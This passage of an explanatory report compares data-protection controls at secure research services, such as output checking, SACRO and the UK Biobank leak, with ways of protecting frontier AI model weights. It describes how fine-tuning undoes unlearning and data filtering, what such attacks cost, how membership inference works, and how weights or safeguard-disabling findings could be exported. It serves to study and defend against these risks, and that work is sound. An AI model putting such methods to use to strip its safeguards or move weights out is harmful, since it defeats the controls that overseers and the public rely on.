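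An attacker may not need any of the forgotten material. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) reports that fine-tuning an unlearned model on public articles was enough to restore hazardous knowledge. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), even harmless text that omits the forgotten content can revive it. Newer methods have not solved the problem. The method in *BLADE* (2026) did very well on tests of forgetting, but its performance still dropped when its developers retrained the model on the forgotten examples.

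The three academics could therefore undo unlearning by accident, because their experiment includes a brief fine-tuning. The coarsened survey doesn't carry this risk. The released file has "50–59" in place of 58, so a researcher could recover the exact number only with information from another source.

### Filtering the training text

A company can get closer to that situation by keeping the dangerous material out of the training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. Their stricter filter discarded documents containing at least two terms from a list linked to biological threats, which removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did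 much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about the removed subjects and about as well on everything else.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, where each step adjusts the weights once. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid a safeguard added after training, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the material, which is good evidence that they had never learned it.

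The experiment had important limits. The models were weak even by the standards of 2025, and the questions covered harmless facts as a proxy for dangerous ones. A filtered model could also use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. A safeguard added after training blocked this, but nothing the team tested withstood fine-tuning combined with information in the prompt. 10,000 steps is also a modest obstacle, since the team's attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips.

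Three follow-ups in 2026 tested how much filtering can achieve. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving biology. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing. With whole-document filtering, the difference was only about 30 times.

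In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also filtered out medical documents, and added a second defence. At regular intervals during training, they made the model worse at predicting some of the documents they had removed. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) left viral proteins out of the training data of models that learn from protein sequences. Predictions for viral proteins became worse, while those for other proteins hardly changed.

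All three teams then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the missing material. The table gives results for the largest model in each study.

| Work | Model | Defence | Fine-tuning on the missing material |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Documents filtered | Resisted up to 305 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Tokens filtered | Took 13 times as many tokens to undo as RMU |
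| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Documents filtered | 0.10 million tokens undid it |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Documents filtered, medicine suppressed | 2.09 million tokens undid it |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion, proteins | Viral proteins filtered | $47 to $79 of chip time undid it |

How much resistance filtering provides evidently depends on the test. Glarou and Jaggi's model was trained on about 20 billion tokens, far fewer than O'Brien's. They counted the filter as undone once the model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered one, while O'Brien and colleagues used exam-style questions. A company therefore couldn't take the 305 million tokens as a general measure of how well filtering protects a model.

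None of these figures is high for a serious attacker. Even with active suppression, Glarou and Jaggi needed fine-tuning text equal to only 0.01 per cent of the original training text. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone who already had suitable text could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100. They also withheld the weights of their own models, including the filtered ones, because of the possible hazard.

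Finding the text may cost more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the hazardous-knowledge collection they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and that genuinely dangerous material might be harder to assemble. This argument is reasonable for some kinds of weapons knowledge but weaker for viral proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are already public. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that restricting new data of this kind would make it safer to release filtered models, so the two controls would depend on each other, much as the Five Safes do.

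### Building a model with removable parts

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a model that comes closer to having a part someone could delete like a column in a dataset. Alongside its ordinary layers, the model has four sets of small modules, one for each of four subjects with both harmless and dangerous uses. During training, the developer routes what the model learns from each subject's text into that subject's modules.

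A developer could remove some of the modules before release. Maiwald and colleagues note that this can produce a full model for trusted users and a restricted one for everyone else. It could save a company from training a frontier model twice. But the developer must choose the subjects before training begins, and the largest models in the experiments had 5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth the size of GLM-5.1.

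### Where a filtered model would be enough

Filtering training data gives weights a partial equivalent of de-identification. It removes one kind of hazard, leaves most other abilities intact and, unlike unlearning, doesn't leave the full knowledge in the weights. In these studies, it had a larger effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could offer the filtered version of a closed model to the public and reserve the full version for trusted users. This resembles a statistical office's choice between a public file and a secure room. They think a developer could train the filtered version first and add the missing material later at reasonable cost.

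Many safety projects could use the filtered version. The three academics want to study false answers to factual questions, and could choose questions unrelated to viruses. If their fine-tuning accidentally weakened the model's refusals, the model would have fewer dangerous facts to reveal.

But safety researchers often have to study the ability that the filter removes. An evaluator can't use a version trained without any virology to find out whether the full model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether fine-tuning defeats the full model's safeguards. De-identified data can fail in the same way, since an economist studying the very rich can't use a top-coded file. But most economists don't study the very rich, whereas dangerous abilities are a central subject of AI safety research.

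Filtering also damages the model's internals. Rathi and Radford trained linear probes, the simple classifiers that the academics plan to use, on their filtered models. The probes could tell medical text from other text almost as well as probes on an unfiltered model, but they struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A researcher could therefore use a filtered model to develop a detector for a forbidden subject, but she would have trouble studying how an unfiltered model organises that subject.

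Deception would be even harder to filter out. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of documents, but fails on tendencies such as toxicity, which don't require such knowledge. Giving false answers on request seems closer to a tendency. Lies appear in novels, court reports and history books, so no list of keywords would catch everything that teaches a model about them. A filter that did succeed would remove the behaviour the academics want to study.

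Filtering also does little to reduce the weights' commercial value. A frontier model that knew no virology could still write software, and a competitor would still want to steal it. The company could let more researchers use such a model on its servers, but it would have to guard the weights almost as carefully as before.

### Practising on an open model

Synthetic records are also useful for practice, and this use transfers to AI much better. The academics could prepare on an open-weight model such as GLM-5.1, much as OpenSAFELY's users test their code on dummy data.

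*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists interpretability research and checking other people's results among the benefits of open weights. Its co-author Z.AI develops the GLM models and so has an interest in promoting these benefits, but they are real. For example, the *Deep Ignorance* team published filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model design. Anyone can compare them to see what removing the documents did inside the model, without asking a company for access.

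For the example project, some of the work done on an open model would carry over directly, and some could only suggest what to expect.

| Part of the project | Use on the closed model |
|---|---|
| Recording and analysis code | Works after changes for the new architecture |
| Number of prompts | A first estimate |
| Most useful layer | A rough guide, for example "about halfway through" |
| The trained probe | None, because its numbers fit only the model it came from |
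| Accuracy of the probe | A prediction to test |
| Whether the probe survives fine-tuning | A prediction to test |

There is no settled rule for deciding when a finding will hold in another model. The fine-tuning needed to undo filtering, as a share of the original training, fell with model size in Rathi and Radford's language models but rose with it in Maiwald and colleagues' protein models. Someone who had studied only one family would have predicted the wrong trend for the other. Some of the difference may come from how the models were trained, since Maiwald's team gave every model the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more.

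The academics should therefore try their method on several open models of different sizes and from different developers. If the probes work on all of them, and no worse on the larger ones, the result is more likely to hold for the closed model. It would still be uncertain, because O'Brien and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the most capable open models were six to twelve months behind closed ones, and because a closed model may also have had training against dishonesty that its developer has never described.

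They could settle the matter with a small test. Suppose fine-tuning cuts the probes' accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points on four open models. The academics would predict in writing that the closed model will show a similar drop, then ask the company to run the same experiment on it once. If accuracy fell by 15 points, they could do more of their exploratory work on open models and ask the company only for occasional checks. If it fell by 45 points, they would have strong evidence that the closed model differs in a way that matters, and a much better case for longer access.

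A company could provide a better stand-in than any of these by training a small model with the same methods and the same kind of architecture as its frontier model. The small model would resemble the best synthetic files, which have the same columns as the real records and similar relationships between those columns. It would reveal something about the company's methods, so the company might give it only to approved researchers. But losing it would do far less harm than losing the frontier model, and the academics could keep a copy at their own universities while they waited for time on the frontier model.

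## Checking what leaves the environment

By the end of their project, the three academics will have probes, plots and accuracy figures on the company's servers, and they can't publish any of these until someone approves their release. Secure research services inspect every result before it leaves, which they call output checking. The services designed their rules to protect the people in the data, so an AI company would have to work out which rules can also protect a model.

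### From request to release

Researchers at OpenSAFELY make the first check themselves. According to *Releasing research outputs from the Level 4 server*, they must apply disclosure controls to their tables, for example by merging groups with very few patients. They then request the files through Airlock, explaining why they want them and how they have protected patients. They may request only files the project needs, and OpenSAFELY limits the files' type, their size and the number of rows in each table.

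Two trained checkers review the request. If they are satisfied, OpenSAFELY moves the files to a website where only people with the right role can see them until publication. If a table fails, the researcher can revise it and ask again.

### The usual rules

Preen, Albashir and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs*, describe a free set of checking tools called SACRO. Its default settings are a good guide to the rules that checkers apply:

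- At least 10 people or firms must contribute to every figure in a table.
- The two largest contributors must account for less than 90 per cent of a total.
- The small contributors together must amount to at least 10 per cent of the largest one.
- Nobody may publish the highest or lowest value in a group.
- A regression must use at least 10 more observations than it has coefficients, because an equation with a coefficient for every person can reproduce every person's answer.

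The two rules about large contributors are called dominance rules, and they mostly protect firms. Suppose 11 firms in a county have total sales of £100 million. One sells £60 million, another sells £31 million and the other nine sell £1 million each. The table includes enough firms, but the two largest account for 91 per cent of sales, so it fails.

The total would have passed the other dominance rule, because the nine small firms' £9 million is 15 per cent of the largest firm's £60 million. That percentage measures how closely the second-largest firm could estimate the largest firm's sales. The second-largest firm could subtract its own £31 million from the published total and conclude that its rival sells at most £69 million, which is 15 per cent too high.

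Felix Ritchie and his colleagues sorted statistics into 14 groups by the risks they share, so checkers don't need a separate rule for every statistic. They class frequency tables, means and medians as unsafe and regression coefficients as safe, which helps explain why the Census Bureau prefers coefficients. They have not yet classified two of the groups, one of which covers the results of cluster analysis.

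### How two harmless tables reveal one person

A table can meet every rule and still identify someone when a reader compares it with another table. This is called differencing. Suppose one project counts the adults in a small town who have been treated for depression, and another makes the same count but leaves out people aged 90 or over. Subtracting the second count from the first gives the number of people aged 90 or over who have been treated, which could be just one.

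| | Treated | Not treated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First project: 18 and over | 41 | 379 | 420 |
| Second project: 18 to 89 | 40 | 379 | 419 |
| Difference: 90 and over | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every published number is far above 10, but anyone who subtracts the second row from the first learns that the town has one resident in her nineties, whom her neighbours can identify, and that she has had treatment for depression.

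Rounding every number to the nearest five would protect her, since both projects would then report 40, 380 and 420. But a checker who sees only one of the tables has no particular reason to ask for rounding. To spot the danger, he would have to remember or look up what the other project published, possibly years earlier and through a different service.

### Fixed rules and judgement

Some services treat their limits as fixed, while others use them as a starting point, which is called principles-based control. Under this approach, a researcher can ask for an exception if she shows that the table is important and discloses nothing confidential, and that the case is unusual. The checker makes the final decision.

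Preen and colleagues prefer this approach, and they give a good example using tables that contain zeros. A table showing that nobody in a district earned more than a certain amount reveals something about everyone who lives there, but a table showing that nobody born without a particular organ developed cancer of that organ reveals nothing. A rule about zeros would either block both tables or release both.

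But judgement requires skilled people. Preen and colleagues cite a 2022 report by DARE UK, a British programme for research on sensitive data, which said that a shortage of output-checking staff was already preventing services from growing. A service with fixed rules can do without human checkers. DataSHIELD, for example, gives researchers a restricted set of commands for analysing records they never see. But it lets them obtain minimum and maximum values, which most services forbid, so an automated service isn't necessarily stricter.

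### What SACRO automates

SACRO automates the routine tests and leaves the decision to people. A researcher types her usual command with "acro" in front of it. The software produces the table, tests each cell and shows her which cells fail and why. She can hide those cells, change the table or request an exception. When she finishes, the software puts her results in a folder with a report for the checkers. They see the failing cells in red on their screen, and the software records their decisions.

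A "pass" means only that a result has met minimum tests that staff would otherwise do by hand. Staff also have to judge requests for exceptions. The only justification given in Preen and colleagues' sample request is that the researcher is a professor.

SACRO does not check for differencing. It tests each table as the researcher produces it, so it would pass both tables from the small town. Preen and colleagues say that comparing a table with earlier ones is considerably harder, partly because services often have no clear rules for doing it. They are working on a way to flag at least some of the risks.

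The evidence that the software runs correctly is stronger than the evidence that it improves checking. Automated tests cover more than 99 per cent of its Python code, and five British services (OpenSAFELY and four Scottish safe havens) tested whether they could install it and gave detailed feedback. Preen and colleagues expect SACRO to make checking cheaper, faster and more consistent, but report no trial in which people checked the same results with and without it. Such a trial should measure missed disclosures as well as hours saved, because a checker who sees "pass" may read the table less carefully.

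### When the result is a trained model

These rules are little help when a researcher trains an AI model on confidential records and asks to take the model away. Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2021), in *Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)*, point out that checkers can read a table but not a trained model. Some models contain original records. A support vector machine, a common tool for sorting cases into categories, has to keep some of its training examples to work, and the researcher may not realise this. A dishonest researcher could also hide records in a large model file. Members of the same team interviewed 14 British and 6 foreign services and found that none had mature procedures for checking models.

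A model can also memorise records, retaining details of particular examples as well as general patterns. Jefferson and colleagues cite work that recovered training examples from GPT-2, and note that a large language model can memorise sensitive text even when it handles new text well.

Someone who already has a person's record may be able to find out whether a model was trained on it. This is called membership inference, and it can reveal private information. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training data also learns that the neighbour has HIV.

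The attack exploits the fact that models tend to be more confident about examples they have seen before. The attacker trains several similar models, some with the neighbour's record and some without it, and observes how confident each one is about her. He then calculates:

ratio = (chance of the real model's confidence if it trained on her record) ÷ (chance of that confidence if it did not)

Suppose the real model is 97 per cent confident about the neighbour, and the attacker's models reach that level eight times as often when trained on her record as when trained without it. The ratio is 8, so the odds that she was in the training data are eight times his earlier estimate.

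### Attacking a model before releasing it

*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) presents SACRO-ML, which lets a service try such attacks on a model before releasing it. Besides the attack just described, it includes one in which the attacker learns from the real model's answers on its actual training records and on records held back for testing. A real attacker would rarely know so much, so the result gives the service an idea of how bad the leak could become if somebody invents a better attack after the model is released.

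SACRO-ML also tests whether a model reveals facts about people. It removes one fact from a record, such as whether a patient smokes, and looks for the value that makes the model most confident. Sometimes this works only because the model has learned a general pattern among patients, such as that people with lung disease often smoke. So the software compares its success rate on training records with its rate on records the model has never seen. If it fills in the missing fact correctly for 12 per cent of the training records and 8 per cent of the others, the ratio is 1.5. Smith and colleagues treat any ratio above 1 as a leak.

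They also warn against relying on averages. Suppose half of 10,000 patients were in the training data. An attack could tell with certainty whether 40 of the patients were included, guess the rest at random, and be right about 50.2 per cent of the time. Those 40 people would have lost their privacy, even though the attack's overall accuracy is barely better than chance.

SACRO-ML can catch some problems before training begins. A decision tree sorts patients into smaller and smaller groups, and by default the usual software allows a group of one. SACRO-ML warns the researcher about this setting, and the service can set a higher minimum, much as it does for counts in tables.

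The attacks work on a model's predictions, so they would probably miss records that someone had hidden in its weights. Smith and colleagues describe the software but do not report how it performed in any real release decision. Most of the models the software supports directly are far simpler than a language model.

There seems to be no agreed level of leakage at which a service should refuse to release a model, and SACRO-ML lets each service choose its own settings. Jefferson and colleagues suggest withholding perhaps a tenth of the records from the researcher so that staff can use them to test her model. A service could also keep the model and let outsiders send it questions. That hides the weights, but membership inference needs only the model's answers, so it can still succeed with more effort.

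### The NHS Foresight model

NHS England kept its best-known model, Foresight, inside its secure environment. Foresight predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, researchers from University College London and King's College London trained it there on de-identified records of about 57 million people. The records contained over 10 billion events, such as hospital admissions and diagnoses, from November 2018 to December 2023. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power but had no access to the data or the model. *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025) reported that the project used Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and that Meta had no access to patients' data either.

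In June 2025 NHS England paused the project after a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) objected, even though the model had stayed inside the environment. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports that the committee had not known that researchers were training an AI model on GP data collected for Covid research. The RCGP wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data beyond its permitted scope (RCGP, 2025). According to the doctors' magazine Pulse, the committee asked NHS England to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, and to stop processing the data as a precaution.

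The privacy campaign group medConfidential (2025) also complained to the regulator. It argued that NHS England could not show it had followed its own procedure for approving the project, and that a line in NHS England's 2020 register of data uses did not describe work that began in 2023. According to *The Adolescent Health Study*, medConfidential's hostile account of the affair, the regulator found NHS England responsible for the data, not Health Data Research UK, the institute that medConfidential blames. The project was still paused.

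These objections mainly concern the project's approval. Even perfect output checking could not have settled whether NHS England was entitled to let researchers train the model.

But medConfidential also reasonably asks why the project's backers promoted the model in May 2025 if nobody outside the environment had seen any results. It quotes an August 2026 preprint in which the researchers say they had measured the model's performance but had not yet asked to export the results when they lost access. The backers' press release mostly described what the researchers believed the model could do, which did not require results. NHS England went further in its case study, saying that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits", which most readers would take as a finding. Researchers can also describe a result in conversation without exporting anything, so the Census Bureau's ban on discussing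 uncleared results is a necessary part of output checking.

The campaign group medConfidential proposes in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that researchers should take findings, but not models, out of the environment. They could test a model inside and publish, for example, which patients do better on a certain drug. A checker can read that statement, and other scientists can dispute it.

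This would work well for research that aims to explain something, but less well for a model that warns of heart attacks, which helps patients only when hospitals can use it. Smith and colleagues add that scientists can't reproduce a result if the model behind it can never leave. A service could reduce both problems by letting approved hospitals and scientists use the model inside the environment, although it would then have to check the model's answers.

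An AI company could adopt medConfidential's rule with much less difficulty, because the three academics don't need a copy of the model.

### How much a size limit protects

An AI company can also limit how much data leaves, a control that does little to protect health records. Suppose the closed model has one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, and the company lets each project export 10 megabytes a day.

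| Material | Size | Time to export |
|---|---|---|
| One probe | 20 kilobytes | Part of the first day |
| Health records: 500,000 people, 100 four-byte fields each | 200 megabytes | 20 days |
| Activations from one layer, last token of 10,000 prompts | 200 megabytes | 20 days |
| Activations from one layer, all 500 tokens of 10,000 prompts | 100 gigabytes | 27 years |
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 274 years |

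The estimate for activations assumes 10,000 two-byte values per token. Within the limit, a thief could take the health records of half a million people in three weeks, but would need almost three centuries to take the weights.

A lower limit wouldn't protect the patients either, because one person's record takes up only 400 bytes. If that record gets out, the patient loses her privacy. But 400 bytes of a model are worthless, because the weights become valuable only when someone has a large part of them.

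The limit has to cover all projects together, because a thief who controlled 100 projects, each with its own allowance, could take the weights in less than three years. The company must also make sure that everything leaves through an exit where it can measure the files. According to medConfidential, UK Biobank's platform had a function for downloading the full dataset.

### What a size limit misses

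At about four bytes per token, 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each take up only about 20 MB, which the academics could export in two days. A competitor might use the answers to train its own model through distillation.

Customers can already collect a model's ordinary answers, so the company gains little by checking those before they leave the environment. Its checkers should concentrate on text that customers can't obtain, such as raw chains of thought or answers from a version with weakened safeguards. The academics need only a few examples for their paper, and a person can read each one before it is released.

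A dangerous finding can be even shorter. If the academics discovered that a certain kind of training example disables the model's safeguards, they could explain how in one sentence. Minimum counts and dominance rules would not catch that sentence, because they test whether a result exposes a person or firm, so somebody has to judge whether publishing it would do harm.

The company's staff know most about that, but they have the same conflict of interest as when they approve projects. Statistical services have good reasons to prefer judgement to fixed rules, but an AI company should limit its own discretion more, with a short list of grounds for refusal and an outside reviewer for disputed cases. In this case, the academics should be able to report at once that the safeguards failed, and publish the method after the company has fixed the fault.

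The statistical rules apply to the academics' other results in different ways.

| Output | Relevant precedent | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over 10,000 prompts | None needed | Release it |
| Plot of accuracy at each layer | Differencing | Release it without layer numbers |
| The fine-tuned model | Models trained on health records | Keep it inside |
| The probe | No tested rule | Keep it inside for now |

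Minimum counts and dominance rules don't apply to the accuracy figure, because the prompts are test questions that no person or firm supplied in confidence. The check for differencing is much more relevant. If the academics report that their best probe works two-fifths of the way through the model, and another team reports that it studied the same point, at layer 40, a competitor who reads both papers can work out that the model has 100 layers, even though neither paper gives that number. The company would therefore need a record of everything it has released about each model, which many statistical services lack for their tables.

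Probes are harder to judge. Statisticians could sort their results into groups because they had long experience of how tables and regressions can reveal confidential data. There seems to be no comparable classification for probes or other products of interpretability research. A 20-kilobyte probe would pass any size limit, and it isn't known how much someone could learn from its numbers besides the width of a layer. The numbers are of little use without the weights, but someone who later stole the model might use them to find the signal for a false answer and suppress it.

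Activations could also reveal what the company used to train the model. Jefferson and colleagues note that attackers generally pose a greater risk when they can see inside a model than when they can only query it. Someone with a suitable recording of activations might learn whether the training text included a person's medical history, which the company should protect. A novelist might use the same method to learn whether the text included her book. The company would probably want to hide that too, but it shouldn't be able to justify doing so as disclosure control.

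The company could develop rules for such outputs by attacking them, as SACRO-ML does to test models. It could give a probe to a team that knows nothing else about the model and see what the team can discover about the model's design and training data. Until it has done this for several kinds of probe, it could keep the academics' probes on its own servers and let other approved researchers run them there to check the published accuracy figures. Nobody would then have to decide whether the probes are safe to release.

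## How well the services have prevented disclosure

UK Biobank, which holds health data on half a million British volunteers, let researchers take files off its remote platform without anyone checking them first. In April 2026 it learned that sellers on a Chinese website were offering its participants' records. The incident is good evidence of what can happen when a service doesn't check outputs, but much weaker evidence about services that check every result.

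### What counts as a failure

People use "breach" for several different events:

- A researcher breaks a rule, for example by lending a colleague her password.
- Confidential data leave the custodian's control.
- Somebody works out whom a record describes.
- Somebody suffers harm, such as a patient whose employer learns of her illness.

A researcher who emails a co-author a harmless table before review breaks a rule without disclosing confidential data. A thief may never open a stolen file. Volunteers may lose trust in a study after a leak, even if nobody identifies any of them. Two services with equally careful researchers could therefore report very different numbers of breaches if one counts every forgotten badge and the other counts only lost data.

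The most serious events are often the hardest for a custodian to detect. It can log the use of a password on its own servers, but it cannot see someone identify a neighbour in a leaked file on a computer it knows nothing about.

### Who would have noticed

A service may have had disclosures it doesn't know about, so how strongly a clean record suggests that it prevented disclosure depends on who could have noticed one.

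| Event | Who might notice | How it could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague borrows an account | The account's owner, or staff who compare login times and places | The two people share an office and neither reports it |
| Somebody photographs a screen | Staff who watch the laboratory's cameras | The researcher works at home |
| A researcher exports records as "results" | An output checker | The service has no checker, or the checker misses a few rows in a long file |
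| A reader identifies someone in a published table | The reader | The reader has no reason to tell anyone |

If the FSRDCs, the ONS's Secure Research Service or the SAIL Databank reported no known bulk theft through exported files, that would be meaningful evidence, because a large set of records would have to get past an output checker. The same statement about photographs would be weaker evidence, particularly for researchers who work at home. Outsiders can spot suspicious code in OpenSAFELY's public log, but only if they read it. None of these services has a reliable way to learn that a reader has identified a patient in a published table.

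### From downloads to a platform

UK Biobank at first let approved researchers download copies of its de-identified records, starting in 2012, according to the Oversight Committee report it published after the incident (UK Biobank, 2026). Their institutions signed a three-year contract to keep the data secure, share it with nobody else and delete it at the end. By mid-2024, researchers on more than 4,000 projects had received data this way.

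Genome sequences were too large to send to researchers, so UK Biobank built a cloud service, the Research Analysis Platform, and opened it to all researchers in 2021. It continued to send out other data until mid-2024, when it made the platform the default and stopped most downloads. Existing projects could keep their copies until their contracts ended, and some researchers obtained exemptions, notably those studying medical images who found that the platform lacked the tools they needed.

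The platform marked UK Biobank's own files as non-downloadable. But researchers have to take their results away to publish them, so it let them download any file they had created. If someone opened the participants' records, changed them slightly and saved them as a new file, the platform treated the new file as results. The rules and the training course forbade this, but neither software nor staff checked for it.

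UK Biobank knew that its platform lacked output checks. In 2025 it had agreed with NHS England and the government to keep general practitioners' records off the platform until the checks were in place. Before the incident, UK Biobank (2026) also issued a tender notice for a system to make sure that exported files contained no participants' records. In March, the month before the listings came to light, medConfidential complained in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that the platform seemed to have no output checking and that nobody independent had assessed it against the Five Safes.

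UK Biobank estimated that checking files by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it decided to wait for an automated system. In the meantime it left hospital diagnoses on a platform that it considered unfit for GP records.

### Three listings

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, whom UK Biobank presumes to be in China, told it by email that its data were for sale on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank's staff searched the site and found more than 160 relevant listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either summary statistics that anyone could already download or help with analysis, but three appeared to offer participants' records.

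| Project the listing led to | How the data got out | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Second Xiangya Hospital | A postgraduate outside the project admitted using a registered colleague's account | UK Biobank depends on the hospital's account of events |
| Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, with the China-Japan Union Hospital | Unexplained | A screenshot showed this project's identifiers, but the dataset came from a different project in Shanghai |
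| Tongji Hospital | A temporary employee used a registered researcher's account, according to the project's leader | The hospital itself searched for further copies |

The first listing advertised records on all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes. Ian Murray, the technology minister, told Parliament that the data on offer could include sex, age, month and year of birth, socioeconomic status, lifestyle and measurements from biological samples, according to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026).

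According to the committee's summary, UK Biobank believes people altered and exported data from the platform in all three cases. The evidence supports this much better for the two borrowed accounts than for the Beijing listing. The committee's detailed findings do not clearly explain how identifiers from the Beijing project ended up beside a dataset from Shanghai.

A second anonymous researcher wrote on 25 April about MUMDATA, a Chinese company that teaches medical data analysis. UK Biobank found a screenshot in the company's training materials and traced it to a project at Soochow University. By June, UK Biobank still did not know whether MUMDATA had handled data beyond those materials.

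### What the investigation could establish

UK Biobank could trace these fragments because it gives each project its own set of made-up participant numbers. A screenshot with a few of those numbers is enough to show which project received the data. Within three days, UK Biobank had written to three Chinese institutions. However, the numbers don't identify the person who took the data, and they are useful only once somebody finds a copy.

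Identifying the person requires good logs. UK Biobank obtained archived logs going back to mid-2024 from the company that runs the platform, but the committee warns that they may be incomplete. In the two cases of borrowed accounts, even a perfect log would have led to the wrong person, because it records only whose account was used. UK Biobank learned who had used the accounts only because the hospitals told it.

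UK Biobank's own monitoring missed the listings, even though a separate firm was already searching the internet and the dark web for its data. The platform company sent alerts about unusual downloads, but only after the files had left the platform. The committee's independent risk expert concluded that without the anonymous email, UK Biobank might never have known about the sales. If UK Biobank had said on 13 April that it knew of no participants' records for sale, the statement would have been true but very weak evidence that none were.

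The claim that nobody bought the data is also uncertain. The committee writes only that it believes no sale took place. John Danesh, a Cambridge epidemiologist who sits on UK Biobank's Access Committee, said more definitely in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security* that swift action had prevented any sale. But UK Biobank's monitoring firm obtained participants' data linked to one of the listings, and the Beijing project's leader apparently obtained a dataset from a seller for his or her own inquiry, so sellers were willing to give data to people they did not know. Xianyu does not deliver data itself, and some sellers used a separate online storage service, so removing the listings would not have recovered any copies people already had.

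The committee was not fully independent. Its chair also leads UK Biobank's committees on risk and information governance, and its secretary was UK Biobank's general counsel, whom it interviewed for the inquiry. It still published findings that embarrassed the organisation, including that managers were slow to tell the board and that participants waited too long to hear from UK Biobank. Those findings are credible because they went against UK Biobank's interests. The committee's conclusion that UK Biobank contained the incident rapidly deserves more caution, since it depends on what the hospitals reported and on sales that nobody could observe.

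### Which controls failed

UK Biobank told the committee that it followed the Five Safes. It did have something to put under each heading.

| Control | UK Biobank's version | Part in the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Approval for health research in the public interest | The projects had approval, but the sellers were not doing the research |
| People | Checks and training for registered researchers | Two people avoided both by borrowing accounts |
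| Settings | A cloud platform that blocked downloads of UK Biobank's own files | Altered copies could leave as results |
| Data | No names, addresses or NHS numbers | The records kept enough detail to be worth selling |
| Outputs | Review of researchers' publications | Nobody inspected exported files |

The entry for outputs is the weakest. Reviewing publications can catch a table that discloses data through carelessness, but it can't catch someone who sells records, because that person has no reason to submit them to a journal.

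Lending an account and exporting a file did more damage together than either would have done alone. If the service had checked outputs, the postgraduate at Second Xiangya could still have looked at the records, but a checker might have stopped the file. Without the borrowed account, the postgraduate would have needed help from somebody on the project. The case illustrates Green and Ritchie's argument that the strength of one control depends on the others.

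At the economist's laboratory, someone with a borrowed password would also have had to get through a locked door and past an administrator, and could not have sent a file out without the Census Bureau's approval. At OpenSAFELY, the same person could not have browsed the records, and two checkers would have reviewed any file before release. The incident tested a remote platform with no output check, so it doesn't show that the FSRDCs or OpenSAFELY would have failed too.

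Those services could still learn from it, because users can lend their accounts on any service with remote access. Training does not seem to have been enough to prevent that here. Louise Thomas, an imaging researcher at the University of Westminster, told the Science Media Centre that she was shocked anyone still casually shared login details, but a custodian with tens of thousands of users has to expect that some will.

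The committee is too optimistic when it says that output checks should make such an incident impossible. Checks would block the route that UK Biobank thinks the sellers used, but they would not stop someone from photographing a screen, because no file passes through the airlock. Screenshots led UK Biobank to three of the projects it investigated, at Second Xiangya, Beijing Chao-Yang and Soochow. Some of those screenshots may have come from old downloads, in which case checks on the platform would not have affected them.

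### Earlier leaks by accident

Researchers had been exposing UK Biobank data by mistake well before the listings appeared. Journals often require researchers to publish the code behind their results, and many do so on GitHub, a website for sharing software. Some uploaded participants' records along with the code.

The Guardian reported on 14 March 2026 that UK Biobank health data had been exposed online dozens of times. One exposed file contained millions of hospital diagnoses, with dates, for more than 400,000 participants, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*. In April, a privacy researcher posting as Cynddl counted 110 copyright notices that UK Biobank had sent to GitHub to have data removed, covering 197 code repositories by 170 developers (*UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*).

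UK Biobank emailed 28,582 researchers when it closed the platform. If all 170 developers were among them, about 0.6 per cent of the researchers had received a notice. This figure is rough, because some of the developers may have left research or copied somebody else's files. The known mistakes still involve far more people than the known attempts to sell data, as Felix Ritchie's view of researchers would predict. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because anyone can search GitHub for leaked files but not for private sales.

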